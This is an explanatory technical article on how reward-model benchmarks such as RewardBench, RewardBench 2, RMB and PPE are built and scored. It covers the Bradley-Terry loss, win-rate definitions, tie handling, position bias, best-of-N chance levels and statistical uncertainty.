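# Benchmarks for reward models: how they are built, how win rates are scored, and what ambiguous tasks do to the results

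## What a reward model is and what a benchmark of it tests

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these scores when they need a quick substitute for human judgment, for instance to pick the best of several drafts or to train a chatbot to give answers that people like. A reward model benchmark tests the scores on a set of prompts, each with two or more answers, one of which somebody has already marked as the best. It measures how often the reward model gives that answer the highest score.

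Reward models became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. In the last step the language model is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert lists it alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Reward models are used mostly where a program can't, to judge style and preferences that are hard to write as rules.

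### Training on preference pairs

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). So a reward model is usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, with the better answer labelled *chosen* and the worse one *rejected*.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and had them rank the answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction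 of the next word, and trained the rest to output one number. When they shuffled all the pairs into a single pool, the reward model overfitted after one pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step prevented this.

To learn from pairs, the training procedure needs a link between two scores and a human choice. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. Then the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

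$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose $A$ scores 2.5 and $B$ scores 1.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, meaning that roughly 73 people in 100 should choose $A$. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would give the same result, since only the gap enters the formula. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt, even if that amount differs between prompts, doesn't change any preference probability. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

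Training then consists of making the observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. A few values show how it behaves.

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted probability of the human choice | Loss |
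|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is close to zero when the model scores the preferred response far above the rejected one, so training barely changes those scores. If the model ranks the two in the wrong order, the loss grows with the gap between their scores, and training pushes the scores strongly in the other direction.

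The formula can represent disagreement between people. If 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 of them choose $A$, the score gap that minimises the total loss is log(73/27), or about 1. If they split evenly, it is zero. But a reward model can also produce a gap near zero on a question with a definite answer, because it has not learned to tell the right answer from the wrong one. The scores alone don't distinguish these two cases, and this problem is worse when interpreting a benchmark result.

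Generative reward models instead write a critique of an answer first and then derive a score from it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preferences, also covers this kind of model. It reports that attempts to build one from an ordinary instruction-following model failed, and that the approach worked only with a model that already reasoned before responding.

### What the scores are for

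Best-of-N sampling is the simpler of the two main uses. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models this way with 16 answers per prompt. Only the top-ranked answer matters, so a reward model fails if it ranks a polished wrong answer first, even if it sorts the fifteen mediocre answers below it perfectly.

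RLHF changes the policy itself. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO): the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the altered policy. Unchecked, it would steer the policy towards any odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point. The policy $\pi$ maximises

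$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where the first term is the average score of its answers, the KL divergence measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on the sort of answers it learned from.

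Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The best policy under the objective above has a known form, which can be solved for the reward. The reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio (the probability of the answer under the trained policy, divided by its probability under the starting model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets one train the policy directly on a fixed file of preference pairs, without sampling new answers, which makes DPO an offline method. A model trained with DPO can also score answers using this ratio, so anyone who has the starting model can test it as a reward model.

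### The parts of a benchmark item

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) did this, and also tested ordinary reward models, in RewardBench, the first benchmark toolkit of its kind. Each item has the parts that most later benchmarks share: a prompt, the answers, a label that marks one answer as better, and a scoring rule. The reward model scores the chosen and rejected answers separately. The item counts as a win if the chosen answer scores higher, and the share of wins is the pairwise accuracy. Random scores would give an accuracy of 50%, though other scoring rules have other chance levels. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stresses, accuracy depends only on the ranking, so a chosen answer that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 5.

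Malik and colleagues list benchmarks built on the same principle for other languages, for images and for AI agents that act on the web. Others test process reward models, which score each step in a chain of reasoning.

The label is the most important part of the item, and it can come from human votes, a check of correctness or another language model. Human votes are the most direct source. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two language models and vote for one, and part of the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations reuses these votes. Voting works for the many questions that have no checkable answer, but the resulting labels also reflect differences in taste among the voters.

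Verifiable correctness avoids that by taking the label from a unit test or a known answer. RewardBench, for example, pairs correct code with buggy code. This method covers fewer qualities, because a unit test can show that a program runs as it should but not whether the explanation around it helps a beginner. The labels also need checking. Malik and colleagues inspected every mathematics item by hand because software that extracts the final answer from written working breaks easily.

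A judge model, meaning a general language model instructed to compare or rate answers, is cheap enough to label anything. The benchmark RMB relies on such judges. For questions of fact, Malik and colleagues had two language models rate each answer independently and kept the answer only if both gave the same verdict. Accuracy on a benchmark labeled this way measures agreement with the judge. Many reward models are also trained on judges' labels; one training set that Malik and colleagues used holds 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A reward model trained on such labels might do well on a benchmark with a similar judge partly because it reproduces the judge's tendencies, including the bad ones.

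### Difficult items and ambiguous items

A reward model can lose an item for two different reasons. One is that the item is *difficult*, meaning that informed judges agree on the answer but reward models often get it wrong. In one mathematics item from RewardBench 2, the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen answer is that it is acute and scalene. All three rejected answers conclude that it is obtuse, one of them on the ground that 80° is greater than 90°. Anyone who remembers school geometry would label this item the same way. Yet Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the best overall average in Malik and colleagues' table, picks the right answer in only 77.6% of the mathematics items.

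*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers. The prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace is better for a gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, while the other leaves the choice to the recipient's taste in 53. The annotators disagreed, and more expertise probably wouldn't bring them together, since some readers want the list and others want the short reply. This item is *ambiguous*. So is any pair in which both answers are equally good, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow.

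Ambiguity also differs from label noise, where an annotator misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two as separate problems. More careful annotation reduces label noise but does not make an item less ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the pairs they examined, and attributed most of the disagreement to taste or vague prompts.

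Difficult and ambiguous items do the same thing to accuracy. Imagine a benchmark of 100 items, 60 of them easy, and a reward model that wins all 60. If the other 40 are geometry problems beyond its ability, its scores order the answers more or less at random, it wins about 20, and its accuracy is 80%. Replace those 40 with necklace questions on which people split evenly, each with a label from one person's vote. The reward model again matches about 20 of the labels, this time because the labels themselves are coin flips, and its accuracy is again 80%. A better reward model could reach 100% on the first benchmark. On the second, no reward model can expect more than 80%. (Real items are less tidy. Votes seldom split exactly in half, which leaves some room above chance, and a difficult item with an attractive wrong answer can drag accuracy below it.)

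How good a reward model's score is depends on how often people agree with one another. The InstructGPT reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained predicted the choices of their own labelers 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers whose data they had not seen 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice would have. People do not always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They picked the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The group was small, and the test concerned how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, which is a personal matter. The researchers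 still dropped the slight preferences from their tests of reward models because of this result.

RewardBench contains both kinds of item in separate sections, and the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 scores nearly the same on each. It gets 76.8% on Chat Hard, which consists mostly of trick pairs with a defensible right answer, and 74.3% on Prior Sets, an average over older collections of human preferences. Lambert and colleagues report that annotator disagreement limits accuracy on collections of this older type to between 60% and 70%. The difference between the sections isn't visible in one model's scores, but it may be visible when several models are compared. Among the nine highest-ranked open models in their table, the eight purpose-built reward models range from 50.7% to 76.8% on Chat Hard but only from 71.4% to 75.3% on Prior Sets. Scores would be expected to cluster like this near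 a ceiling, although similar training data could also produce the clustering.

Researchers also conflate difficulty with ambiguity. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) ranks the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by the difference between the ratings that a language model gave the two answers, and labels the pairs with the smallest difference "difficult". It describes its examples of these pairs as "subtle or ambiguous". *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026) reports a similar overlap outside reward modelling, in a contest on judging the similarity of stories. One team relabelled 39 sample items and found that many of those its system had marked as difficult were ambiguous. The organisers examined items on which few of the competing systems had matched the human label, and found highly ambiguous stories but no clear annotation errors. People had to reread the items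 to establish this, because the systems' scores alone could not show that the items were ambiguous.

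## How win rates are defined and computed

"Win rate" has at least three meanings in work on reward models. Each is a share of comparisons won, but they differ in what is compared and in who or what picks the winner.

### Three quantities with one name

The win rate of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, write it for $N$ preference pairs as

$$\text{Pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) > r(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\right]$$

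The bracketed term equals 1 when the chosen answer, the one labeled in advance as the answer that should win, scores higher, and 0 otherwise. If a judge model compares the two answers together and picks one instead of scoring each, the term equals 1 when it picks the chosen answer.

A model-level win rate compares two language models, $A$ and $B$. Both answer the same $n$ prompts, and a judge (a person, a judge model or a reward model) compares their answers $a_i$ and $b_i$ to each one:

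$$W(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(x_i, a_i, b_i)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the judge prefers $A$'s answer, 0 if it prefers $B$'s, and usually ½ if it prefers neither. No label records which answer is correct. A win rate of 60% for $A$ describes how it compares with $B$ under that judge, not how good it is on an absolute scale.

A reward model can reproduce a model-level win rate and still misjudge many individual pairs. Suppose people prefer model $A$'s answer to model $B$'s on 60 of 100 prompts, and the reward model also prefers $A$'s answer on 60. If the two sets of 60 prompts are statistically independent, the reward model and the people agree on $A$ about 36 times and on $B$ about 16 times, for a pairwise accuracy of 52%. If the two sets overlap as little as possible, they agree on only 20 prompts. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) therefore checks both pairwise accuracy and a matrix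 of win rates between language models.

The remaining meaning concerns a policy $\pi$ that somebody has improved with a reward model, set against a baseline $\pi_0$:

$$W(\pi,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_0}\left[v(x,y,y')\right]$$

This model-level win rate averages over prompts and over the answers each policy might write. Researchers often treat it as evidence about the reward model behind $\pi$, but the formula doesn't include that reward model, and the result also depends on the training settings and the final judge's preferences.

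*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison. A language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge model picked the best through rounds of pairwise comparison, once with a page of evaluation instructions and once without. Where the two picks differed, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the result as a win, a loss or a tie. Selecting from eight answers changes what the user receives, much as a new policy would, although the experiment involved no policy training. The instructed judge generally won more often. Yue and colleagues attribute its weaker results partly to a mismatch between the preferences in the instructions and those of the final judge.

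The win rate in such a comparison depends on which prompts are included in the denominator. For example, the two judges might pick the same answer on 60 of 100 prompts, with the instructed judge winning 22 of the other 40, losing 12 and tying 6. If identical picks count as ties and each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 55%. Leaving out the identical picks raises it to 62.5%, and leaving out all the ties raises it to 64.7%.

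### When two scores are equal

Ties also affect pairwise accuracy, though to a lesser extent. Zhou and colleagues use a formula with a strict inequality, which counts an equal score as a loss. This seldom matters for a reward model that outputs a finely graded number, but generative reward models often write a rounded score on a fixed scale, and two different answers can easily both get 7.5.

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model that rates one answer at a time from 0 to 10. With 32 billion parameters, the model gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs, on average across five test sets. The paper counts each tie as half a win, which is what breaking ties at random would give on average.

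If $w$ is the share of pairs won outright and $t$ is the share tied, accuracy is $w$ when ties count as losses, $w + t/2$ when they count as half wins, and $w/(1-t)$ when the evaluator drops them. The half-win column below gives the accuracies Song and colleagues report, and the columns on either side follow from those accuracies and their tie rates.

| Test set | Ties (%) | Ties as losses (%) | Ties as half wins (%) | Ties dropped (%) |
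|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 5.1 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeBench | 9.0 | 70.1 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| RewardBench | 5.0 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| PPE, human votes | 11.3 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 10.4 | 64.8 | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| Average | 8.2 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

Counting ties as losses instead of half wins lowers win rates by 4.1 points on average. The 32-billion-parameter model leads the 14-billion-parameter version by only half a point in the paper's overall average, so two groups with different tie rules could easily disagree about which reward model is better.

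A reward model that gives every answer a 5 ties on every pair, so its win rate depends entirely on how ties are scored. If ties count as losses, it scores 0%, which makes it look worse than random guessing. If ties are dropped, it has no score at all, and a model that separates only the easiest tenth of the pairs could reach 100%. If ties count as half a win, the constant scorer gets 50%, which is about right for a model that can't tell answers apart. Some scores on RewardBench 2 suggest that it gives partial credit too. Malik and colleagues report 40.3% for one reward model on a subset of 160 items, which matches 64.5 wins but no whole number of wins.

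Averaging several scores for the same answer removes most ties. When Song and colleagues averaged two scores per answer, the tie rate fell to 2.3% and overall accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.6%. With eight scores, the tie rate fell to 0.47% and accuracy rose to 81.4%. They name the high tie rate as one key reason that averaging works, but resolving ties can't explain the whole gain. Their overall figure averages four benchmarks, with the two halves of PPE merged, and on that basis 7.5% of pairs were tied. Under half credit, resolving all of those ties correctly would add at most 3.7 points, and accuracy rose by 4.2. Averaging must also have corrected some pairs that the model had ranked the wrong way round.

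Song and colleagues suggest that the few remaining ties are probably ambiguous cases, but their results are evidence against using ties to detect ambiguity. After eight scores, 0.89% of the pairs labelled by human votes were still tied, as were 0.73% of the pairs with checkable answers. Ties in the second group come from difficulty, since those items have a right answer.

### When the order of the answers changes the verdict

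A judge model that reads two answers in one prompt may favour whichever comes first. This position bias can badly distort a benchmark's results. If the chosen answer always came first, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%.

The usual defence against position bias is to run each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Open Rubric System* for OpenRS, in which an unmodified language model writes criteria for a pair of answers and then compares the answers on each criterion. They accepted a preference only if both orders produced it, and recorded contradictory verdicts as a tie ("Same").

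Suppose a judge recognises the better answer in 70% of pairs, whatever the order, and picks the first answer in the other 30%. If it sees each pair once, in random order, it scores about 85%, which is the 70% it knows plus half of the rest. If it sees each pair in both orders, it has 70% wins and 30% ties. Its score is then 85% if ties get half credit, 70% if they count as losses, and 100% if they are dropped. Under half credit, using both orders does not change the expected score. It requires twice as many calls to the judge, but it removes the random variation caused by the choice of order and shows how many verdicts depended on position.

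With OpenRS, contradictory verdicts ranged from 4.7% of pairs, for gpt-oss-120b on JudgeBench, to 28.3%, for the small model Qwen3-8B on the Chinese part of PPE's human votes. With its strongest judge, Qwen3-235B, OpenRS had 20.1% ties on that Chinese subset and a reported accuracy of 82.3%. If all those ties had counted as losses, accuracy could not have exceeded 79.9%, so they must have received some credit or been excluded from the calculation. The judge consistently picked the human favourite in about 72% of pairs if ties received half credit, or about 66% if they were excluded.

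Jia and colleagues argue that allowing a "Same" verdict filters out ambiguous comparisons, but the evidence is mixed. On RewardBench 2, whose items are meant to have a right answer, the tie rate falls from 26.9% with Qwen3-8B to 10.6% with Qwen3-235B, so the smaller judge's own limits account for many of its ties. But on the Chinese votes, all six judges have tie rates of at least 20%, and each ties more often there than on any other public benchmark. Ambiguity would explain why stronger judges help so little on those votes.

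Benchmarks may also understate how often ties occur in practice. When Jia and colleagues trained a policy with OpenRS, the share of "Same" verdicts rose from about 30% to 45% by step 70 and stayed there. Answers from a single policy resemble one another more than answers in a typical benchmark pair do.

### Averaging over subsets

Most benchmarks contain several subsets, and somebody has to combine them into one number. If subset $k$ has $n_k$ items and accuracy $a_k$, the two common choices are

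$$\text{equal weights: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \qquad\qquad \text{weights by size: } \frac{\sum_k n_k a_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Malik and colleagues weight the six subsets of RewardBench 2 equally, although the largest has 495 items and the smallest 102. One item in the 160-item subset on precise instructions therefore moves the final score about three times as much as one item in the largest subset. Equal weights make sense if each subset tests a separate skill, and weighting by size makes sense if the items are a fair sample of what users ask. On RewardBench 2, the choice of weights reverses the order of at least one pair of reward models.

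Averages also depend on which subsets they include. Yue and colleagues average five RewardBench 2 subsets, leaving out Ties, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the six-subset averages on the benchmark's leaderboard. RMB's overall score averages pairwise accuracy with best-of-N accuracy, and random guessing gives different results on the two.

### One chosen answer against several

Best-of-N accuracy asks more of a reward model, because the chosen answer has to beat every rejected one. For $M$ prompts, where prompt $i$ has $P_i$ rejected answers, Zhou and colleagues define it as

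$$\text{Best-of-N accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i}\mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i,y_i^{\text{chosen}}) > r(x_i,y_{ij}^{\text{rejected}})\right]$$

The product is 1 only if all the comparisons succeed. RewardBench 2 has three rejected answers per prompt in most subsets. A reward model that scores at random therefore has a 25% chance of success, because each of the four answers is equally likely to get the top score. This is higher than the 12.5% ($0.5^3$) that three independent comparisons would give, because all three comparisons use the same score for the chosen answer.

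The calculation with 12.5% goes wrong because the three comparisons share a score, that of the chosen answer. If the chosen answer beats one rejected answer, its score is probably on the high side, and its chance of beating the next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it beats both, its chance against the last is 3/4. Multiplying gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The same dependence helps a reward model that is better than random. How much it helps depends on how the scores are spread, so the table below assumes bell curves of equal width, with the curve for chosen answers shifted towards higher scores.

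| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Best-of-four if comparisons were independent (%) | Best-of-four with a shared score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 70 | 34 | 47 |
| 80 | 51 | 61 |
| 90 | 73 | 78 |

A reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy would score about 61% on best-of-four items built from equally hard pairs. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The RewardBench 2 items are different and harder, but the change from pairs to best-of-four could alone explain much of the drop.

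A judge that compares answers two at a time doesn't give each answer a single score that applies across comparisons. If it flipped a coin for each of three comparisons, its best-of-four accuracy would be 12.5%. Some results on RMB's helpfulness items fit this explanation, with judges scoring lower on best-of-N than scoring models with similar pairwise accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, and InternLM2-20B-Reward, a scoring model, both have a pairwise accuracy of 76.3%, but their best-of-N accuracies are 53.6% and 58.5%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another judge, has higher pairwise accuracy than the scoring model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (67.5% to 65.3%) but lower best-of-N accuracy (36.5% to 47.2%). However, the judge Mistral Large and the scoring model Eurus-RM-7B are almost level on both measures, so the lack of a shared score is probably only part of the explanation.

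Other procedures have different chance levels. A judge that reads all four answers at once and picks the best would be right 25% of the time by guessing. Jia and colleagues compare the chosen answer with each rejected one in both orders, and record a win if it beats them all, a loss if any beats it, and a tie otherwise. If ties get half credit, a judge that flipped a coin for every comparison would average about 22% with three rejected answers. RMB's lists have at least two rejected answers. With exactly two, a reward model that scores at random would be right one time in three.

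### How uncertain a win rate is

A benchmark is a sample of possible items, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that difference, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The precise-instruction subset of RewardBench 2 has 160 items, and several strong reward models score close to 40% on it. The standard error of a 40% score is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/160}$, or 3.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 7.6 points, in each direction, from roughly 32% to 48%.

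When subsets are weighted equally, the small ones can contribute most of the uncertainty in the average. The leading reward model in Malik and colleagues' table scores 84.1% overall. If each subset score is treated as a simple proportion, the standard error of the overall score is about 1.1 points, and nine-tenths of the variance comes from the three smallest subsets, which hold fewer than a quarter of the items. The runner-up is 2 points behind, which would be too small a gap to show which model is better if the two had answered separate sets of items.

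They answered the same items, though, and this can make the comparison sharper. Only the items on which two models differ tell them apart. If one model alone is right on $b$ of $n$ items and the other alone is right on $c$, the lead is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{lead}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

When one reward model leads another by 5 points on 160 items, the standard error of that lead depends on how many items only one of them gets right. If the leader alone is right on 14 items and the other alone is right on 6, the standard error is 2.8 points. If those counts are 40 and 32, it is 5.3 points, and the lead means very little. Readers of a leaderboard that reports only accuracies can't tell which case applies.

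These formulas also assume that items are independent. RMB has over 18,000 pairs but only about 3,200 prompts, and pairs that share a prompt tend to succeed or fail together. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.3 points if every pair counts as an independent observation and 0.7 points if every prompt counts as one. The true standard error is probably between these two values.

Repeated runs are no substitute for items either. Yue and colleagues used 100 items from each subset to develop their instructions and tested on the rest, averaging three runs. For the precise-instruction subset that left 60 items. Qwen3-8B improved there from 30.0% to 42.8%, but each figure has a standard error of around 6 points. Three runs smooth out the judge's randomness and leave the luck of those 60 items untouched. (The improvement in the overall average, from 57.0% to 70.5%, rests on far more items and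 is much harder to put down to chance.)

None of this covers wrong labels. A standard error shrinks as a benchmark grows, while a 5% rate of wrong labels stays at 5%.

### What accuracy discards

Accuracy throws away the size of the score gap $\Delta$, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Two standard measures score that probability instead of the ranking:

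$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

Lower is better for both. Log loss is the familiar training loss, computed here on the benchmark's pairs.

Two reward models can each win 80% of pairs but have different score margins. For example, one might win by 2 and lose by 0.2, while the other wins by 0.2 and loses by 2.

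| Reward model | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Reckless | 80% | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Always equal scores | 50% (half credit) | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The overconfident model does worse on both the Brier score and log loss than a model that gives each response a 50% chance, because it is most confident when it is wrong. Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. One pair can add at most 1 to the Brier sum, but a pair in which the model scores the rejected response 20 points higher adds about 20 to the log loss, so a few wrong labels can account for most of the total.

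Unlike accuracy, the Brier score and log loss improve when a reward model's probabilities reflect how much people disagree. Suppose 73% of people prefer one answer and the label comes from one person chosen at random. Any reward model that ranks the popular answer first has an expected accuracy of 73%. If it assigns that answer a probability of 0.73, its expected Brier score is 0.20 and its expected log loss is 0.58, the lowest possible values for this item. If it assigns 0.99, they rise to 0.26 and 1.25.

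These measures depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but can make the log loss much worse. When a critic marks answers from 0 to 10, its marks aren't log-odds, so a gap of 5.5 between two of them doesn't represent 99.6% certainty. Gaps can also grow without becoming more informative. In one variant of Song and colleagues' method, the model earned more reward the further it separated chosen from rejected answers. It kept widening the gaps after it had the order right, and training collapsed. A fair comparison therefore first divides each model's gaps by a constant, fitted on separate pairs so that the probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

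## RewardBench: hand-checked pairs with one intended answer

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in March 2024. Until then, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets, whose labels record whichever answer the annotators chose. In a RewardBench pair, one answer is meant to be better for a reason anyone can check, such as the other answer having a bug, getting a fact wrong or failing to do what the prompt asked.

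### Where the pairs come from

The benchmark has 2,985 pairs in four main sections. (An appendix to the paper gives 2,958, probably with two digits transposed.)

| Section | Pairs | Sources | What separates the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval (290), MT-Bench (68) | A strong answer against a much weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | LLMBar (419), MT-Bench (37) | Mostly, whether the answer follows the instruction |
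| Safety | 740 | XSTest (404), new refusal prompts (200), Do-Not-Answer (136) | Whether the answer refuses when it should |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack (984), PRM800K (447) | Correct code or mathematics against incorrect |

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are chatbot tests with stored answers from many language models, so Lambert and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer to the same prompt. In the easiest Chat subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot, wrote the rejected ones. Another subset pairs Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B because their answers have almost the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters), so a reward model gains little there by favouring long answers. The MT-Bench pairs are based on GPT-4's ratings out of 10. Chat matches answers rated 10 with answers rated 1, and answers rated 9 with answers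 rated 2 to 5. Pairs with closer ratings, 7 or 8 against 5 or 6, went into Chat Hard.

The Safety category tests for two opposite faults. In 490 pairs, the prompt asks for something harmful, and the chosen answer is a refusal or another harmless reply. In the other 250, the prompt only sounds harmful, and the chosen answer helps while the rejected one refuses.

The programming pairs in the Reasoning category come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 problems in each of six languages. Each problem has a working solution and a buggy one, and the two often differ by only a token or two. Each mathematics pair contains a human-written reference solution and a wrong solution from a version of GPT-4.

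### How people checked the labels

Several people read the pairs, although some sources, including LLMBar, had already been manually checked by their creators. They were instructed to drop a pair if both answers were wrong, but never because the choice was hard, since that would have made the benchmark artificially easy. They dropped about 10% of the MT-Bench data. In one discarded pair, the chatbot is asked to play Iron Man and describe the best part of the job. GPT-4 had rated a long speech that begins "Greetings, I am Iron Man AI" above a one-line reply that stays in character. In another, both answers are chocolate chip cookie recipes with factual errors, and the weaker one calls for 16 chocolate chips.

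Some faulty pairs passed the hand check. One accepted MT-Bench item asks how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph. "Amazon" appears seven times, but the chosen answer gives two and the rejected answer gives one. Under the guidelines, this pair should have been removed. It is one of only three accepted pairs that the paper prints in full, too small a sample to estimate how common such errors are.

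At least some of the 37 MT-Bench pairs in Chat Hard are probably ambiguous, even though the section is meant to be difficult. Lambert and colleagues note that the answers in these pairs mostly differ in style, for instance in length, and that they kept GPT-4's preference as long as there was some reason for it.

### An easy pair and an adversarial pair

One of the Safety prompts asks how best to describe an assassination in a book. The chosen answer gives ten writing tips, such as setting the scene and building tension. The rejected answer refuses and suggests a story with positive values. Few people would hesitate to pick the chosen answer, and the best reward models get more than 90% of the pairs in this subset right.

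Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a set of pairs for testing whether judge models can tell if an answer follows its instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), the paper that introduced it, divides the pairs into 100 natural ones, adapted from human preference data, and 319 adversarial ones. In an adversarial pair the rejected answer departs from the instruction but often looks better on the surface. The largest adversarial subset, Neighbor, takes its rejected answers from a closely related instruction. An invented example shows the idea:

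- **Prompt:** Give three differences between alligators and crocodiles.
- **Chosen:** Alligators have broader snouts. Their lower teeth are hidden when the mouth is shut. They mostly live in fresh water.
- **Rejected:** a well-organised page, with headings, on three ways in which alligators and crocodiles are alike.

Anyone who rereads the prompt will pick the first answer. Starling-RM-34B, one of the stronger reward models in the paper, scores the right answer higher in 91.0% of the natural pairs but only 31.3% of the Neighbor pairs. Its Neighbor result is well below chance, so it must be responding to a real difference between the answers but scoring the wrong one higher. Some models trained with DPO do much better here than their overall scores suggest. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, for example, gets 83.6% on Neighbor and 71.0% on the natural pairs.

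### How the sections combine

The final score in the paper also includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, made up of older preference data. Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of the others because of its noise and its lack of clearly defined tasks:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, the leading model in the paper, scores 89.0% this way. Its average over the four main sections alone, which later papers usually quote, is 90.8%, so the two kinds of score shouldn't be mixed in one comparison.
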